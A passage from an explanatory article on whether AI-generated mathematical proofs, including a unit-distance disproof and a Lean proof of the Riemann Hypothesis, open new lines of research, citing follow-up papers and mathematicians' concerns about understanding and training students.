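Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and also sits on the group that advised OpenAI, told Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually shows in the new avenues it opens. Both sides could accept this as a test.

The unit-distance disproof of May 2026 has had the most time to produce follow-up work. By early August, OpenAI could list five papers that followed it:

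- *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov
- *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, by Pohoata
- *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH*, by Saha, Xu and Ye
- *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals*, by Goh and Hatami
- *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, by Lee, Pohoata and Zhu.

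The first paper is probably the most striking. It concerns how many different sums and how many different products can be made from two members of a set of n numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven sums and nine products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set, at least one of these counts must be nearly as large as n². The paper's title states that this fails for real numbers. The third and fourth papers are about theoretical computer science, so the disproof had already influenced work outside geometry.

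This supports Nguyen's view that machine proofs can open new lines of work and don't always close a subject. It also fits the letter's emphasis on understanding, because nine mathematicians had reduced the proof to a few pages and explained why it worked, and two of them, Bloom and Sawin, co-wrote the sum-product paper. However, OpenAI chose the examples and had no reason to mention results that nobody had used.

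The Riemann Hypothesis is a better test of whether people can use a proof they do not understand. Within two days, volunteers had combined Alpöge's code with an earlier Lean project to prove Robin's inequality. Mathematicians have also published many theorems that begin "assuming the Riemann Hypothesis", and they can now drop the assumption. These uses require only that the hypothesis is true, as Nguyen would expect. But mathematicians already knew the conditional theorems and the connection to Robin's inequality. To apply the proof's method to other problems, as happened with unit distances, someone will have to find it in 17 million lines of code.

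A few months is too short a time to test the letter's larger fear, that mathematics will run out of students and ideas. After five years, someone could count how many of the solutions to the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release have led to papers that use their arguments and not just their conclusions, and compare the result with a sample of similar problems that people solved in the 2010s. That count would still leave out the people who, like Yuen, would have learned their trade by working on one of those problems for years.
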